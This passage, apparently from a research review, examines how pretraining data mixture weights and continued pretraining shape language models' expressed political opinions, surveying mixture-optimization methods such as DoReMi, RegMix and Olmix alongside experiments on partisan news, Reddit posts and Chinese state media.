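and falls only to 0.9, so support goes from about 79% to 75%. The table adds a prompt that is nine times likelier in B, and a mixture that goes further toward B.

| Prompt | 90% A, 10% B | 50% A, 50% B | 10% A, 90% B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in both sources | 75% | 55% | 35% |
| Nine times likelier in A | 79% | 75% | 55% |
| Nine times likelier in B | 55% | 35% | 31% |

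A prompt can be more likely in one source because of its wording or because that source discusses the subject more often. A source that rarely mentions rent control has little influence on the answer to a question about it, even with a large mixture weight.

How much real sources differ in this respect has to be measured. *DEMix Layers* (2021) describes a model that has a separate component for each of eight sources and combines their predictions with the same formula. After about 100,000 tokens of Reddit text, the model assigned a probability of only about 80% to Reddit being the source, with 11% for a general collection of web pages and 8% for news. If that much text leaves some doubt about the source, a one-sentence question will often leave more, and changing the mixture weights should then noticeably affect the answer. A developer could estimate the effect for each question by training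 a small model on each source and comparing the probabilities the models assign to the prompt.

### How real networks depart from the formula

Real models produce less varied text than their training data contains. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, gave three open model families the first few tokens of passages from their own training data and compared the models' continuations with the originals. Their measure can be read as an effective number of distinct continuations. For OLMo, it fell from 339 in the data to 297 in sampled text, a drop of 12%. The drop was about 8% for Pythia and GPT-Neo. With greedy decoding, the drop was between 31% and 35%.

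These were continuations of two to four tokens, not opinions, but if the same narrowing affects opinions, it would distort how the model's answers respond to weights. For example, if a model squares the odds of each answer, odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, and the fall from 75% to 55% support would appear as a fall from 90% to 60%.

When a model has limited capacity, its response to reweighting can be abrupt. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) examined models trained on web pages mixed with a smaller amount of text dense in facts. Below a certain share of the mixture, which depended on the size of the model, the dense text could bring no benefit. The proposed explanation is that a small model lowers its loss most by using its capacity on the more common text, until the rarer text becomes frequent enough to be worth learning. A general attitude to rent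 control probably takes far less capacity than thousands of separate facts, so opinions may not show such a threshold, though the particular arguments of a small community might.

Networks also generalize across topics. In the formula, only texts that could contain the prompt affect the answer, so upsampling detective stories would not change the answer to a question about rent control that never appears in them. A real network uses the same parameters for both topics. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on third-person stories about human characters could transfer the characters' traits to the assistant. Even arbitrary habits carried over, such as mentioning crows after an unrelated trigger. That experiment added new text, so it does not measure how much reweighting would change answers, but it shows that a developer cannot predict an answer from text on the same subject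 alone.

Post-training creates a further difference. A base model can continue a prompt in the voice of many speakers, and its answers can divide as theirs do, but an assistant usually answers as one character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarizes the view that pretraining teaches a model to imitate the speakers in its corpus, and that post-training builds the assistant from fragments of many of them. If that assistant always supports rent control, reweighting the training text from 90/10 to 50/50 might not change its answer, or might reverse it.

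Some evidence suggests that the assistant keeps some of what the model learned in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) identified directions in a model's internal activity that corresponded to character traits early in pretraining, and found that pushing the finished assistant along them still changed its behaviour. This shows that representations of traits survive post-training, but not that the proportions of opinions in the corpus do.

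### Loss weights and repeated text

A developer can give a source more weight by drawing its documents more often or by multiplying their loss. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, proved that the two are equivalent if every training step uses the whole dataset, but not if each step uses a small random batch, as in practice. Multiplying the loss makes the steps noisier and training slower. Drawing documents more often is faster, but the model overfits small sources. In one experiment, a translation model learned from 600,000 English–Romanian sentence pairs and 40 million English–French ones. When the Romanian pairs were drawn much more often, the model overfitted them before it had finished learning the French.

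In some networks, giving some training examples more weight in the loss eventually has no clear effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, weighting mistakes on one class up to 256 times as heavily as mistakes on the other. Early in training, this changed how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the 10,000 training images, the weights had no clear relationship to the predictions.

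The reason is that the networks could classify every training image correctly. Weights influence which errors a model makes when it can't avoid them all. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later explained the effect mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Leaving out some of the images of one class did change the predictions, and loss weights failed to undo that change.

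This result mostly does not apply to pretraining, because it took many passes over the data to appear. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned a language model to recognize paraphrases, its predictions under the more extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle, whereas such models usually get three or four. Pretraining runs like Olmo 3's make only a few passes even over heavily upsampled sources. A model that sees most documents once or a few times cannot memorize them all, so mixture weights keep their effect. A language model also can't match every writer, since different writers continue the same words differently, but this alone would not preserve the weights' effect. When Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the images, loss weights still had little effect because the networks had memorized the wrong labels.

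The exception is a small source that the developer repeats dozens of times. Developers are more likely to do this now that, according to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), the supply of text limits pretraining. In its experiments, repeated documents made up a tenth of the training tokens, and the most damaging number of repetitions wasted about a third of the largest model's computation. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) found that a model with 520 million parameters did better on unseen text after eight passes over a fixed pool than after four or sixteen. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports that repetition becomes harmful sooner for predictable text, such as code, than for prose. So if a developer upsamples a small community's writing, the model will probably get worse at predicting that community's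 new posts well before the weights lose their effect.

### Tuning the weights instead of deriving them

A developer can accept all these objections and still use mixture weights, because pollsters and developers need weights for different purposes. A pollster uses them to estimate something unknown, such as public support for rent control, and has to trust them because there is usually nothing to check the estimate against. A developer can take the public's answer from a good survey, train a model, measure its answer, and adjust the weights until the two answers agree, even if the weights don't equal any group's share of the population.

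For example, if 55% of the public supports rent control and the prompt is nine times as likely to appear in source A as in source B, the right mixture is 10% A and 90% B, even if B's writers are a tiny minority. Giorgi and colleagues moved toward this approach by choosing their variables, minimum group size and smoothing based on how well the predictions matched measured health. Their repaired weights were useful because they had been tested against outcomes, even if some assumptions behind them were false.

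The same example shows how little a developer can control by adjusting one number. The 10/90 mixture gives 55% for that prompt, but only 35% for a more neutral wording and 31% for a wording typical of B. The developer can adjust only one number with two sources and 23 with 24 sources, but a population's opinions cover hundreds of questions, which users can phrase in many ways. The sources also limit the range of support a model can express. An ideal predictor of these two sources can't go below 30% or above 80%, so if only 20% of the public supports rent control, no mixture will match public opinion.

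Tuned weights also give a developer less reason to trust answers that nobody has checked. A pollster derives weights from respondents' characteristics, so if the assumptions hold, the same weights correct answers about both guns and rent. A developer who has tuned weights on rent control has no such reason to expect better answers about guns, and those answers could easily get worse. The developer would need to hold out some survey questions during tuning, then test whether the model's answers to those had also moved closer to the public's.

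## How mixture weights are optimized for performance

Trying many mixtures at full size would take too much compute, so developers experiment on small proxy models and assume that weights that suit a small model will also suit a large one. So far they have tuned the weights for prediction loss and test scores rather than for the opinions the model expresses.

### DoReMi

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind and Stanford introduced an influential early method and applied it to the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. The Pile's compilers had set the original weights by judgement.

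They first trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on the original weights. Its loss on a passage roughly indicates how well a model of that size can learn to predict it.

Then they trained a proxy model of the same size from scratch and changed the weights as it learned. At each step they subtracted the reference model's loss on each source from the proxy's to get the excess loss, counting it as zero on any token that the proxy predicted better. They multiplied each source's weight by the exponential of its average excess loss and rescaled the weights to sum to one, with a small correction that keeps every weight above zero.

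Suppose three sources each start with a third of the weight. The proxy's loss is 0.4 higher than the reference model's on forum posts, 0.1 higher on news, and no higher on code. After one update, the weights are about 41% for forum posts, 31% for news, and 28% for code. The proxy then learns more from forum posts, its excess loss on them shrinks, and their weight grows more slowly.

In symbols, the procedure looks for

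min over the proxy's parameters, max over π, of Σ_k π_k × (proxy's loss on source k − reference model's loss on source k).

The maximum puts the weight on the source where the proxy's loss most exceeds the reference model's, and the minimum trains the proxy to reduce that gap. The comparison with the reference model matters because some text is unpredictable. Every model has a high loss on a list of random serial numbers, for example, so a method that favored high loss would waste training on it. When Xie and colleagues weighted sources by the proxy's loss alone, the resulting models were less accurate.

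Finally, they averaged the weights over the proxy's training run and used the averages to sample training text for a model with 8 billion parameters. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one.

The large model's average accuracy over five tests was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on the original weights. It reached that model's final accuracy in 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Its loss was also lower on all 22 sources, including those given less weight. Xie and colleagues suggest that very easy and nearly random sources need little text, so the training data can include more text from sources that also help the model learn others.

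The method gives a source more weight when a small model is slow to learn it, regardless of which population wrote it. The changes were large enough to alter the political content of the mixture. The Pile's general web crawl rose from 11% to 61%, while physics and mathematics papers from one archive fell from 11% to 0.4%. On another dataset, which Google had used for its own models, news ended at 2% and forums at 4%. The weights Google had tuned on test scores were almost the same for those two sources, at 2% each.

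### Later criticism of DoReMi

*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested DoReMi and four other ways of choosing weights on six combinations of sources, using models with 160 million parameters. None of the five beat equal weights on all six combinations, and DoReMi beat them on three. On a combination of web pages, code and Wikipedia, DoReMi raised average perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 41.6 with equal weights to 48.5.

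They trace the problem to DoReMi's update rule, which assumes that training on a source lowers the loss on that source alone. In practice, text from one source also affects predictions on others. The test was somewhat unfavourable to DoReMi, which aims to help the source that is furthest behind, not to lower the average loss. But equal weights require no search, and Chen, Miao and colleagues note in their survey of mixing methods that researchers still regard equal weights as a strong baseline.

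Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) raised a different doubt in *RegMix*. They trained one-billion-parameter models on several mixtures of the Pile and averaged their scores on 14 benchmarks. The average was 45.1 with the original weights and 46.8 with DoReMi's, but training on the web crawl alone also gave 46.8. DoReMi may have been at a disadvantage, because five of the original 22 sources were no longer available and its published weights had to be rescaled. Even so, much of its benefit on the Pile may have come from replacing papers and patents with ordinary web pages.

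The weights also depend on the proxy. With a 1-billion-parameter proxy, DoReMi gave more weight to a collection of pages linked from Reddit than to the general crawl. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on those weights still beat the baseline, but by less than the one trained on weights from the smaller proxy. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) shows that DoReMi's weights fluctuate widely throughout training, so their average settles only after the proxy has processed a lot of text.

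### Fitting a regression to many small models

Most developers who publish their methods now use a simpler approach. They train many small models, each on a different fixed mixture, and measure each model's performance. Then they fit a regression that predicts performance from the mixture weights, use it to find the mixture with the best predicted performance, and train the large model on that mixture.

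Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures of the 17 sources of the Pile that were still available. They drew the mixtures at random around the sources' shares of the collected text, so that some mixtures were nearly even and others consisted almost entirely of one source. They measured each model's loss on held-out web pages, which had tracked benchmark scores better than the loss on Wikipedia or any other source. They then fitted a linear regression and an ensemble of decision trees to predict this loss from the mixture. The regression could score a million candidate mixtures in under ten seconds, and they averaged the hundred with the lowest predicted loss.

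The predictions were tested on 64 models with a billion parameters each, trained on mixtures not used to fit the regressions. The rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.97 for the decision trees and 0.88 for the linear regression. Training all 512 small models took about 2% of the computation needed to train one large model. The choice of mixture also mattered a good deal. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best of the 64 models scored 14.6 points higher than the worst.

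Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, replaced the general-purpose regression with a specific formula. The loss on outcome i is

L_i = c_i + b_i exp(t_i1 π_1 + t_i2 π_2 + … + t_im π_m).

Here c_i is the part of the loss that no mixture can remove, b_i sets the scale, and t_ij measures how strongly text from source j affects outcome i. A negative t_ij means more text from source j lowers the loss. The formula is log-linear because the logarithm of L_i − c_i is a linear function of the weights.

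In an invented example, the loss on forum posts is 2 + exp(−3 × the forum's weight). Raising the forum's weight from 10% to 20% lowers the loss from 2.74 to 2.55, and two more 10-point increases lower it to 2.41 and then 2.30. Each increase removes 26% of the remaining loss above 2, so the gains shrink as the weight grows. A developer who has fitted such a curve for every outcome can see when adding forum text is no longer worth the code or science it displaces.

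Chen, Hu and colleagues, who were critical of most methods, fitted the formula to full training runs on their six combinations of sources and found that it explained 99% of the variation in loss. In the published version of *Data Mixing Laws* (2025), a billion-parameter model trained with weights chosen using the formula matched one trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture.

### Olmix

The methods differed in almost every detail, and few of their designers had explained their choices. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested these choices one at a time while developing the training data for Olmo 3. The table compares their final procedure with the two earlier ones.

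| | RegMix | Data mixing laws | Olmix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in each proxy model | 1 million (closer to 15 million in the released code) | 70 to 410 million | 30 million |
| Number of proxy models | 512 for 17 sources | 20 for 7 sources | 3(m + 1) for m sources |
| Regression | Decision trees | Log-linear | Log-linear, fitted separately to each task |
| Finding the best weights | Random search | Search | Exact solution, with a penalty for leaving natural proportions |
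| Limit on repeating a source | No | No | Yes |

Most of these tests used a web crawl divided into the 24 topics defined by Wettig and colleagues, one of which is politics. Mixtures were judged by training models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and measuring the models' loss on the correct answers to 52 sets of problems in mathematics, code and question answering.

Proxy models can be very small, but they predict larger models' results less reliably if they are too small. Chen, Murray and colleagues trained proxies and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures. The rank correlation between the proxies' results and the larger models' results was about 0.9 for proxies with 15 million parameters or more, and 0.73 for proxies with 1 million.

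The number of proxy models needed grows in proportion to the number of sources. With m sources, the log-linear formula has m + 1 unknowns for each task (b_i drops out because the weights sum to one), so at least m + 1 proxy models are needed. With about three times that many, the chosen mixture came close to the best one found. For 24 topics, that is 75 proxy models, far fewer than would be needed if every pair of sources required its own experiments.

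The number of proxy runs also explains why earlier researchers disagreed about the best regression. The log-linear formula predicted best once there were 75 or more runs. Decision trees needed more than 118 to become accurate, and Liu, Zheng and colleagues had 512. Chen, Hu and colleagues gave the log-linear method only ten runs for seven sources, where the later rule would call for 24, and the resulting mixture did worse than equal weights.

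The mixture with the lowest predicted loss did not produce the best large model, because an exact search also finds mixtures that look good only through errors in the regression. Adding a penalty for moving away from natural proportions produced a better model, even though its predicted loss was slightly higher. A developer who optimized weights for opinions would run the same risk, and probably a larger one if the opinion measurements were noisier than the task losses.

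The list of sources also changes while a model is in development. Chen, Murray and colleagues started with the 24 web topics, then added six other datasets and code in 15 programming languages, revised one dataset, removed another, and split a collection of scientific papers by topic. They ended with 64 sources. Choosing the weights again after every change took 832 proxy runs in total.

A developer who adds a new source can save compute by keeping the old sources in fixed proportion to one another and estimating only how to divide the weight between the old group and the new source. If three sources had weights of 25%, 25% and 50%, and a new one receives 60%, the old ones become 10%, 10% and 20%. This method works badly when old and new sources affect the same tasks. In one case, adding code meant reconsidering the weight of web pages about software, but most other topics could keep their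 relative weights.

| Method | Proxy runs | Improvement over natural proportions |
|---|---|---|
| New weights for every source after each change | 832 | 12.2% |
| Old proportions kept | 216 | 11.6% |
| Old proportions mostly kept | 272 | 12.0% |

The improvement is in the average loss on the 52 sets of problems. The best mixture also took about 20,000 training steps to match the result that natural proportions reached after 61,000. These gains are substantial, but natural proportions are an easy baseline to beat on a test of mathematics and code, because most crawled text is neither. The Allen Institute used the method for Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, but the controlled comparisons only included models with up to one billion.

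### Whether good weights transfer to larger models

These methods depend on small experiments predicting the results of large ones. Liu, Zheng and colleagues assumed that if one mixture beats another for a small model trained briefly, it will also do so for a large model trained for longer. Their correlation of 0.97 supports this, but they measured it on randomly drawn mixtures, many of them poor. Small models can be accurate enough to separate good mixtures from bad ones but not to identify the best of the good ones.

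Some recent results contradict the assumption that weights chosen in small runs also work in larger ones. When Yuan and colleagues increased the amount of training data tenfold, the relative importance of some sources reversed. The curves they fitted to the small runs also predicted the larger-scale losses poorly for two discussion sites, Stack Exchange and Hacker News. Chen, Hu and colleagues had earlier seen a similar failure with shortened runs. On their seven-source dataset, log-linear weights fitted to short runs gave a perplexity of 37.7 in the full run, worse than the 26.4 from equal weights.

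Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, looked for the reason by training models of three sizes on the same mixture of mathematics and general knowledge. The loss on mathematics fell 2.4 times as much from the small model to the large one as from the small to the medium, while the loss on general knowledge fell 4.3 times as much. So a larger model does not improve on everything in proportion, and the kind of text that most needs extra weight can change as the model grows.

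Their formula therefore includes the model's size, M. It treats the training text as a blend of a few hidden components, such as factual recall and reasoning, and predicts the loss as

L = C + Σ_i K_i / (s_i^α_i × M^β_i),

where s_i is component i's share of the mixture. The exponent β_i says how quickly the loss on that component falls as the model grows.

A simple example shows why the best weights change with model size. Suppose two components are equally hard for the proxy and every α equals 1, so the proxy's best mixture is half and half. Suppose also that β is 0.1 for the first component and 0.4 for the second. In a model 100 times larger, at equal shares, the first component has four times as much removable loss left as the second, and the best mixture gives it two thirds of the text. Keeping the proxy's half-and-half mixture would leave 11% more removable loss than the best mixture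 would.

Li, Gu and Zhang fitted the formula to models with up to 7 billion parameters, of which 150 million were active for any one token. They then used it to choose a midtraining mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active. The search took half as much computation as earlier methods, and the benchmark scores were up to 3% better. They also predicted benchmark accuracy. A lower loss doesn't always mean a higher score, so they first fitted a curve from over 200 separate losses to each test score.

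Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a theory of these shifts. All sources teach some common skills, such as grammar, and each also teaches rarer, specialized skills. A model can learn only a limited number of skills, so the specialized skills of different sources compete, and a source's weight helps determine which ones the model learns. Some skills also take more examples to learn well, which moves the best weights toward sources that are harder to learn. Using this theory, they fitted losses more closely than earlier formulas did, with fewer adjustable parameters, and chose good mixtures for models larger than those they had fitted.

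*Data Mixing Laws* and its successors don't have to assume that the best mixture is the same at every model size. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) also predicted the losses of larger models from smaller ones, including models trained on both images and text. Li, Gu and Zhang report lower errors with their own formula, however. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) applied the same kind of test to scarce sources, where repeating the data limits how much weight a source can usefully get. Current evidence favours training proxy models at several sizes and forecasting how the best weights change, over copying the best weights from a single small size.

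### Opinions as the outcome

These experiments change only the weights of existing text, so they are direct evidence about reweighting. They show that weights affect loss and task scores, and that developers can often predict the effects before training the large model. None of the experiments measured opinions, so they don't show whether reweighting changes those too, or whether developers could predict the change.

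No published study appears to have used regression to predict a model's opinions or values from its mixture weights. The closest work, such as Xu and colleagues' study of Supreme Court cases, compares models with existing corpora. Other researchers have chosen weights to make one model imitate another, which could transfer opinions only as a by-product.

The missing experiment could use existing methods. The outcome in *Olmix* already depends on the probability a model assigns to a given answer, so a developer could record the probabilities of "support" and "oppose" from the same proxy models. The sources can also be narrower than "web pages" or "code", which matters because a developer trying to change a model's opinions would want to reweight websites with different editorial lines. Liu, Zheng and colleagues repeated their procedure with 100 individual websites as the sources, including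 those of the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. After 1,000 small training runs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.99 on models about 60 times larger.

Rank correlation with the large model, which justifies most small proxies, is not enough when the target is an opinion. A developer who wants better test scores only has to know which mixture ranks first, but an opinion can overshoot its target, so the developer also has to know how far each mixture will shift it. If support for rent control rose by 4 points over the range of mixtures in the proxy and by 20 in the large model, the two could rank every mixture identically, and a developer who relied on the proxy would still miss the target.

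Small proxies may also have no stable opinions to measure. The *Olmix* proxies have 30 million parameters, fewer than any of the models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found to prefer the label "A". Scoring the text of each answer instead of its letter would avoid that bias, but a proxy might still learn only which words are common in political text and not which side the text takes. The developer would have to train pairs of small and large models on the same mixtures and check that their opinions change in similar ways as the mixture changes.

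Two of the final *Olmix* mixtures improved on natural proportions by nearly the same amount, 12.0% and 12.2%, although they allocated about 6.7% of the training tokens differently. This suggests that developers may be able to reweight text without making a model worse. If many mixtures perform almost equally well, a developer could choose among them by the opinions they produce. It is unknown whether those opinions would differ noticeably.

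## Experiments that change the training text and measure political opinions

Several teams have changed a model's training text and then measured its political opinions, nearly all by training an existing model further on one kind of text. These experiments can show that the text caused the change in opinions, which a correlation cannot, even one as strong as the 0.88 that Ceron and colleagues found between corpora and models. But they are a poor guide to how far opinions would move if a developer raised a source's weight from 10% to 20% and kept the rest of the corpus.

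### Partisan news and Reddit posts

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, assembled six corpora of roughly equal size, one each of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and the same three from Reddit. The centrist Reddit corpus came from forums that are not about politics. The researchers filtered out hateful posts and continued pretraining two older models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on each corpus. GPT-2 predicts the next token, and RoBERTa predicts words hidden anywhere in a sentence.

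The researchers measured opinions with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements such as "Mothers may have careers, but their first duty is to be homemakers." The answers give an economic score from left to right and a social score from liberal to conservative, both between −10 and 10. For RoBERTa, they compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose" as the missing verb in "I … with this statement". GPT-2 wrote a reply to each statement, and a separate model classified the reply as agreeing or disagreeing.

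The models generally moved toward the politics of the new text. RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, but most of the other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa more than news did on the social scale (1.60 points versus 0.64), and news moved it more on the economic scale (0.90 versus 0.61). Feng and colleagues suspect this is because news often covers the economy, while political arguments on social media are more often about social issues.

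They also split each corpus at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In most cases, the model trained on the later text ended up further from the centre. However, when RoBERTa was trained for longer on more partisan text, its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score changed somewhat but remained far from the extremes of 10 and −10.

The smaller shifts may not be real changes of opinion. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites research finding that surveys don't work on base models at all, because the answers vary too much with the wording of the prompt. That variation could easily produce a change of 0.6 on a 20-point scale. Feng and colleagues themselves mention complaints that the compass test's statements are vague and its scoring is unclear.

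They also fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four of the partisan versions to detect false political claims and hate speech. The version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts classified 86.0% of the claims correctly (averaged over true and false ones), compared with 88.8% for the original. The left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, usually by a point or two. The added text therefore affected performance on these tasks as well as answers to a questionnaire, but the effects on the tasks were small.

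### Chinese state media

In a larger investigation, *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues used six studies to examine whether governments that control their press also influence language models. Their main causal evidence comes from a training experiment on Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had been trained on very little Chinese text.

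They continued its pretraining on three Chinese corpora, each in a separate run:

- scripted news, meaning newspaper articles that follow a text written by the central government
- other news from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
- general web pages from CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, matched by length and without close copies of state-written text

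The comparison runs are the best part of the design. Training a mostly English model on any Chinese text might change its answers in Chinese simply because it learns the language better. The web pages show how large that effect is. The ordinary state-controlled news shows what the model learns from Chinese journalism about similar subjects, so any further change from the scripted articles is closer to the effect of the government's own wording. The scripted and ordinary articles are imperfectly matched, because some topics are as broad as "business and finance" and the articles may discuss different events.

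Each run used 64,000 training examples of up to 512 tokens, and the researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 examples. To save computation, they trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones fixed. They then fine-tuned the original model and every saved copy on the same 6,706 instructions, mostly in English, so that the models could answer questions. They asked each model 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the further-trained model or the original gave the answer more favourable to the government.

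If the training had no effect, the further-trained model would win about half of these comparisons. After only 6,400 examples of scripted news, it won almost 80%. Training on the other two corpora also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When the researchers asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The model trained on ordinary state-controlled news answered no and described a hybrid system. The model trained on scripted news also answered no, and called China a democratic country.

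The win rate rose by about 30 points in the first tenth of the training. The other nine tenths could add at most 20 more, because a win rate cannot exceed 100%. A win rate also measures how often an answer is more favourable, not by how much, so a model could win every comparison by adding one mildly flattering sentence. It is therefore useful that Waight and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own as positive or not. Scripted news again had the largest effect on these ratings.

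The training had much less effect on answers about other countries, so the model had not just become more complimentary about governments in general. On questions about China asked in other languages, the model trained on scripted news shifted most in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. These languages rank in the same order by how many tokens they share with simplified Chinese. Answers in English shifted less than those in Chinese. A developer who reweights text in one language can therefore expect uneven results among users who speak different languages.

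The experiment gave similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, and with fewer trainable parameters. The effect was smaller when the researchers translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese. This is a reason to doubt that the effect would survive a commercial developer's much longer post-training.

The other five studies connect this experiment to real corpora and commercial models. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 3.1 million, shared long passages with state-coordinated media (scripted news and articles from a government-backed study app). Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who gave those sites a weight of zero would leave most of the matching documents in the corpus.

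Commercial models have probably also trained on this material. GPT and Claude models that were given the first half of a phrase typical of state-coordinated media completed it almost word for word in 3% to 10% of cases. When Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China in Chinese and English, nine human raters, who did not know which answer was which, chose the Chinese one as more favourable 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other countries. The result was similar for questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

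The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the press is less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. This is a correlation, and press freedom is associated with many other differences in what people write. The training experiment makes the researchers' explanation more plausible, but that experiment covers only one country.

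### Continued pretraining as a stand-in for reweighting

Waight and colleagues would have preferred to train many models from scratch on different mixtures, but they call this "prohibitively expensive" and describe their experiment as an imperfect approximation. It has several weaknesses for a developer who wants to forecast the effect of new mixture weights, and most of them make the effect look too large.

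The most basic one is that the added text isn't mixed with other text. In the rent control example at the start, doubling the forum's weight raised the share of favourable passages from about 40% to 44%. If the developer instead trained the finished model only on the forum, its support would move toward the forum's own 65%, and reaching that level would be a change about six times as large. How far it moved would depend on the learning rate and the number of steps, which the experimenter chooses, so the result would reflect the forum's opinions and the length of the training more than the effect of a weight.

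The same contrast exists in the Chinese experiment. All of its new text was scripted news, whereas state-coordinated media make up 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. That share reaches 24% among documents about some political subjects, so the gap is smaller for the questions that matter, but most of those documents still come from elsewhere.

Timing also exaggerates the effect. A network that trains on one kind of text after another partly overwrites what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Waight and colleagues point out that their models saw the state's articles last, so those articles probably had more influence than they would have had in the middle of a long run. All 64,000 examples contain at most 33 million tokens, while Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion. If the scripted news had been spread evenly through the original pretraining, it would have been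 less than 0.002% of the text, and it is very unlikely that it would have had the same effect.

The effect of new training text also depends on how much the model has already learned. Llama 2 was trained on very little Chinese, so it had few competing accounts of Chinese politics in that language. RoBERTa was trained on plenty of English, and most of the shifts that Feng and colleagues produced in it were small. Feng and colleagues suggest that the leanings a model acquires in its original pretraining are hard to change. The two experiments measured opinions too differently to compare the sizes of their effects directly, but reweighting English political text is probably more like the RoBERTa experiment.

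Fine-tuning experiments offer more direct evidence that mixing weakens an effect. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. All the reactions in a training set came from one belief about oneself, such as being incapable. The models then chose answers expressing that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on kinds of questions that were not in the training. The effect was weaker when the researchers mixed in reactions from a second belief, which is relevant to political corpora because they nearly always contain opposing beliefs.

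They also tested whether it matters who is speaking. When a Llama model learned the reactions as its own replies, its answers shifted by 22.0 points. The shift was 16.5 points when the same sentences appeared as another person's thoughts, and 11.2 points when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. Pretraining text consists mostly of other people's words, so experiments that present opinions as the model's own replies may overstate how much the same opinions would shift its answers if they appeared in pretraining text.

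Continued pretraining could also understate the effect of reweighting. A short run with few trainable parameters may not undo tendencies that a model formed over trillions of tokens, whereas changing the mixture from the start of pretraining could prevent them from forming. No experiment described here measures the net effect of these errors, so it is safest to use such results only to infer the likely direction of a change.

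A modified version of the experiment would come closer to reweighting. The experimenter would continue pretraining on the full mixture in two runs from the same checkpoint, with the forum at 10% in one run and 20% in the other, and keep everything else the same, including the learning rate. Any difference in opinions beyond normal variation between runs would then come from the forum's weight in the mixture. Because that weight would differ only late in training, the experimenter would also need to repeat the comparison from earlier checkpoints to see how the difference changes.

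### Models trained from scratch on one group, period or country

A model trained from scratch has no habits left over from earlier training, and a few researchers have trained such models on text from a single group of people. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022), in *CommunityLM*, collected about 4.8 million tweets from American Twitter users who followed only Republican politicians and about the same number from users who followed only Democratic ones. They used each group's tweets to train one small GPT-2 model from scratch and to further train the existing GPT-2.

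The researchers then had each model complete sentences such as "Dr. Fauci is the" 1,000 times and scored the completions as positive, neutral or negative. They used the scores to predict which party liked each of 30 people and groups more, and checked the predictions against a national survey from April 2020, just after the period the tweets covered. Democrats gave the higher rating to 70% of them, so always guessing "Democrats" would be right 70% of the time.

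| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always guess Democrats | 70% |
| Existing GPT-2, prompted to answer as a member of each party | 77% |
| GPT-2 trained from scratch on each party's tweets | 91% |
| GPT-3 Curie, prompted to answer as a member of each party | 93% |
| Scoring the actual tweets that mention the name | 93% |
| Existing GPT-2, trained further on each party's tweets | 97% |

For methods with several prompts, the table gives the result from the best prompt. With only 30 items, the gap between 91% and 97% is about two items. The models trained from scratch learned whom each party likes, but searching the tweets worked about as well. After ten passes over the data, about two thirds of the tweets that the further-trained models generated were copies of tweets in the training data.

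Jiang and colleagues trained models on three mixtures of tweets, one all Republican, one all Democratic and one with equal numbers from each party. They did not train models on mixtures in between. Their test determines which party likes someone more, and it doesn't measure where the combined model's opinions fall between those of the other two.

*Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (2023) describes language models adapted to coronavirus news from single outlets, such as CNN, Fox News and NPR. The researchers compared the models' predictions with Pew survey answers. To represent people who follow several outlets, they combined the single-outlet models. This avoids training a new model for every combination of outlets, but it does not show what one model would learn from all of them together.

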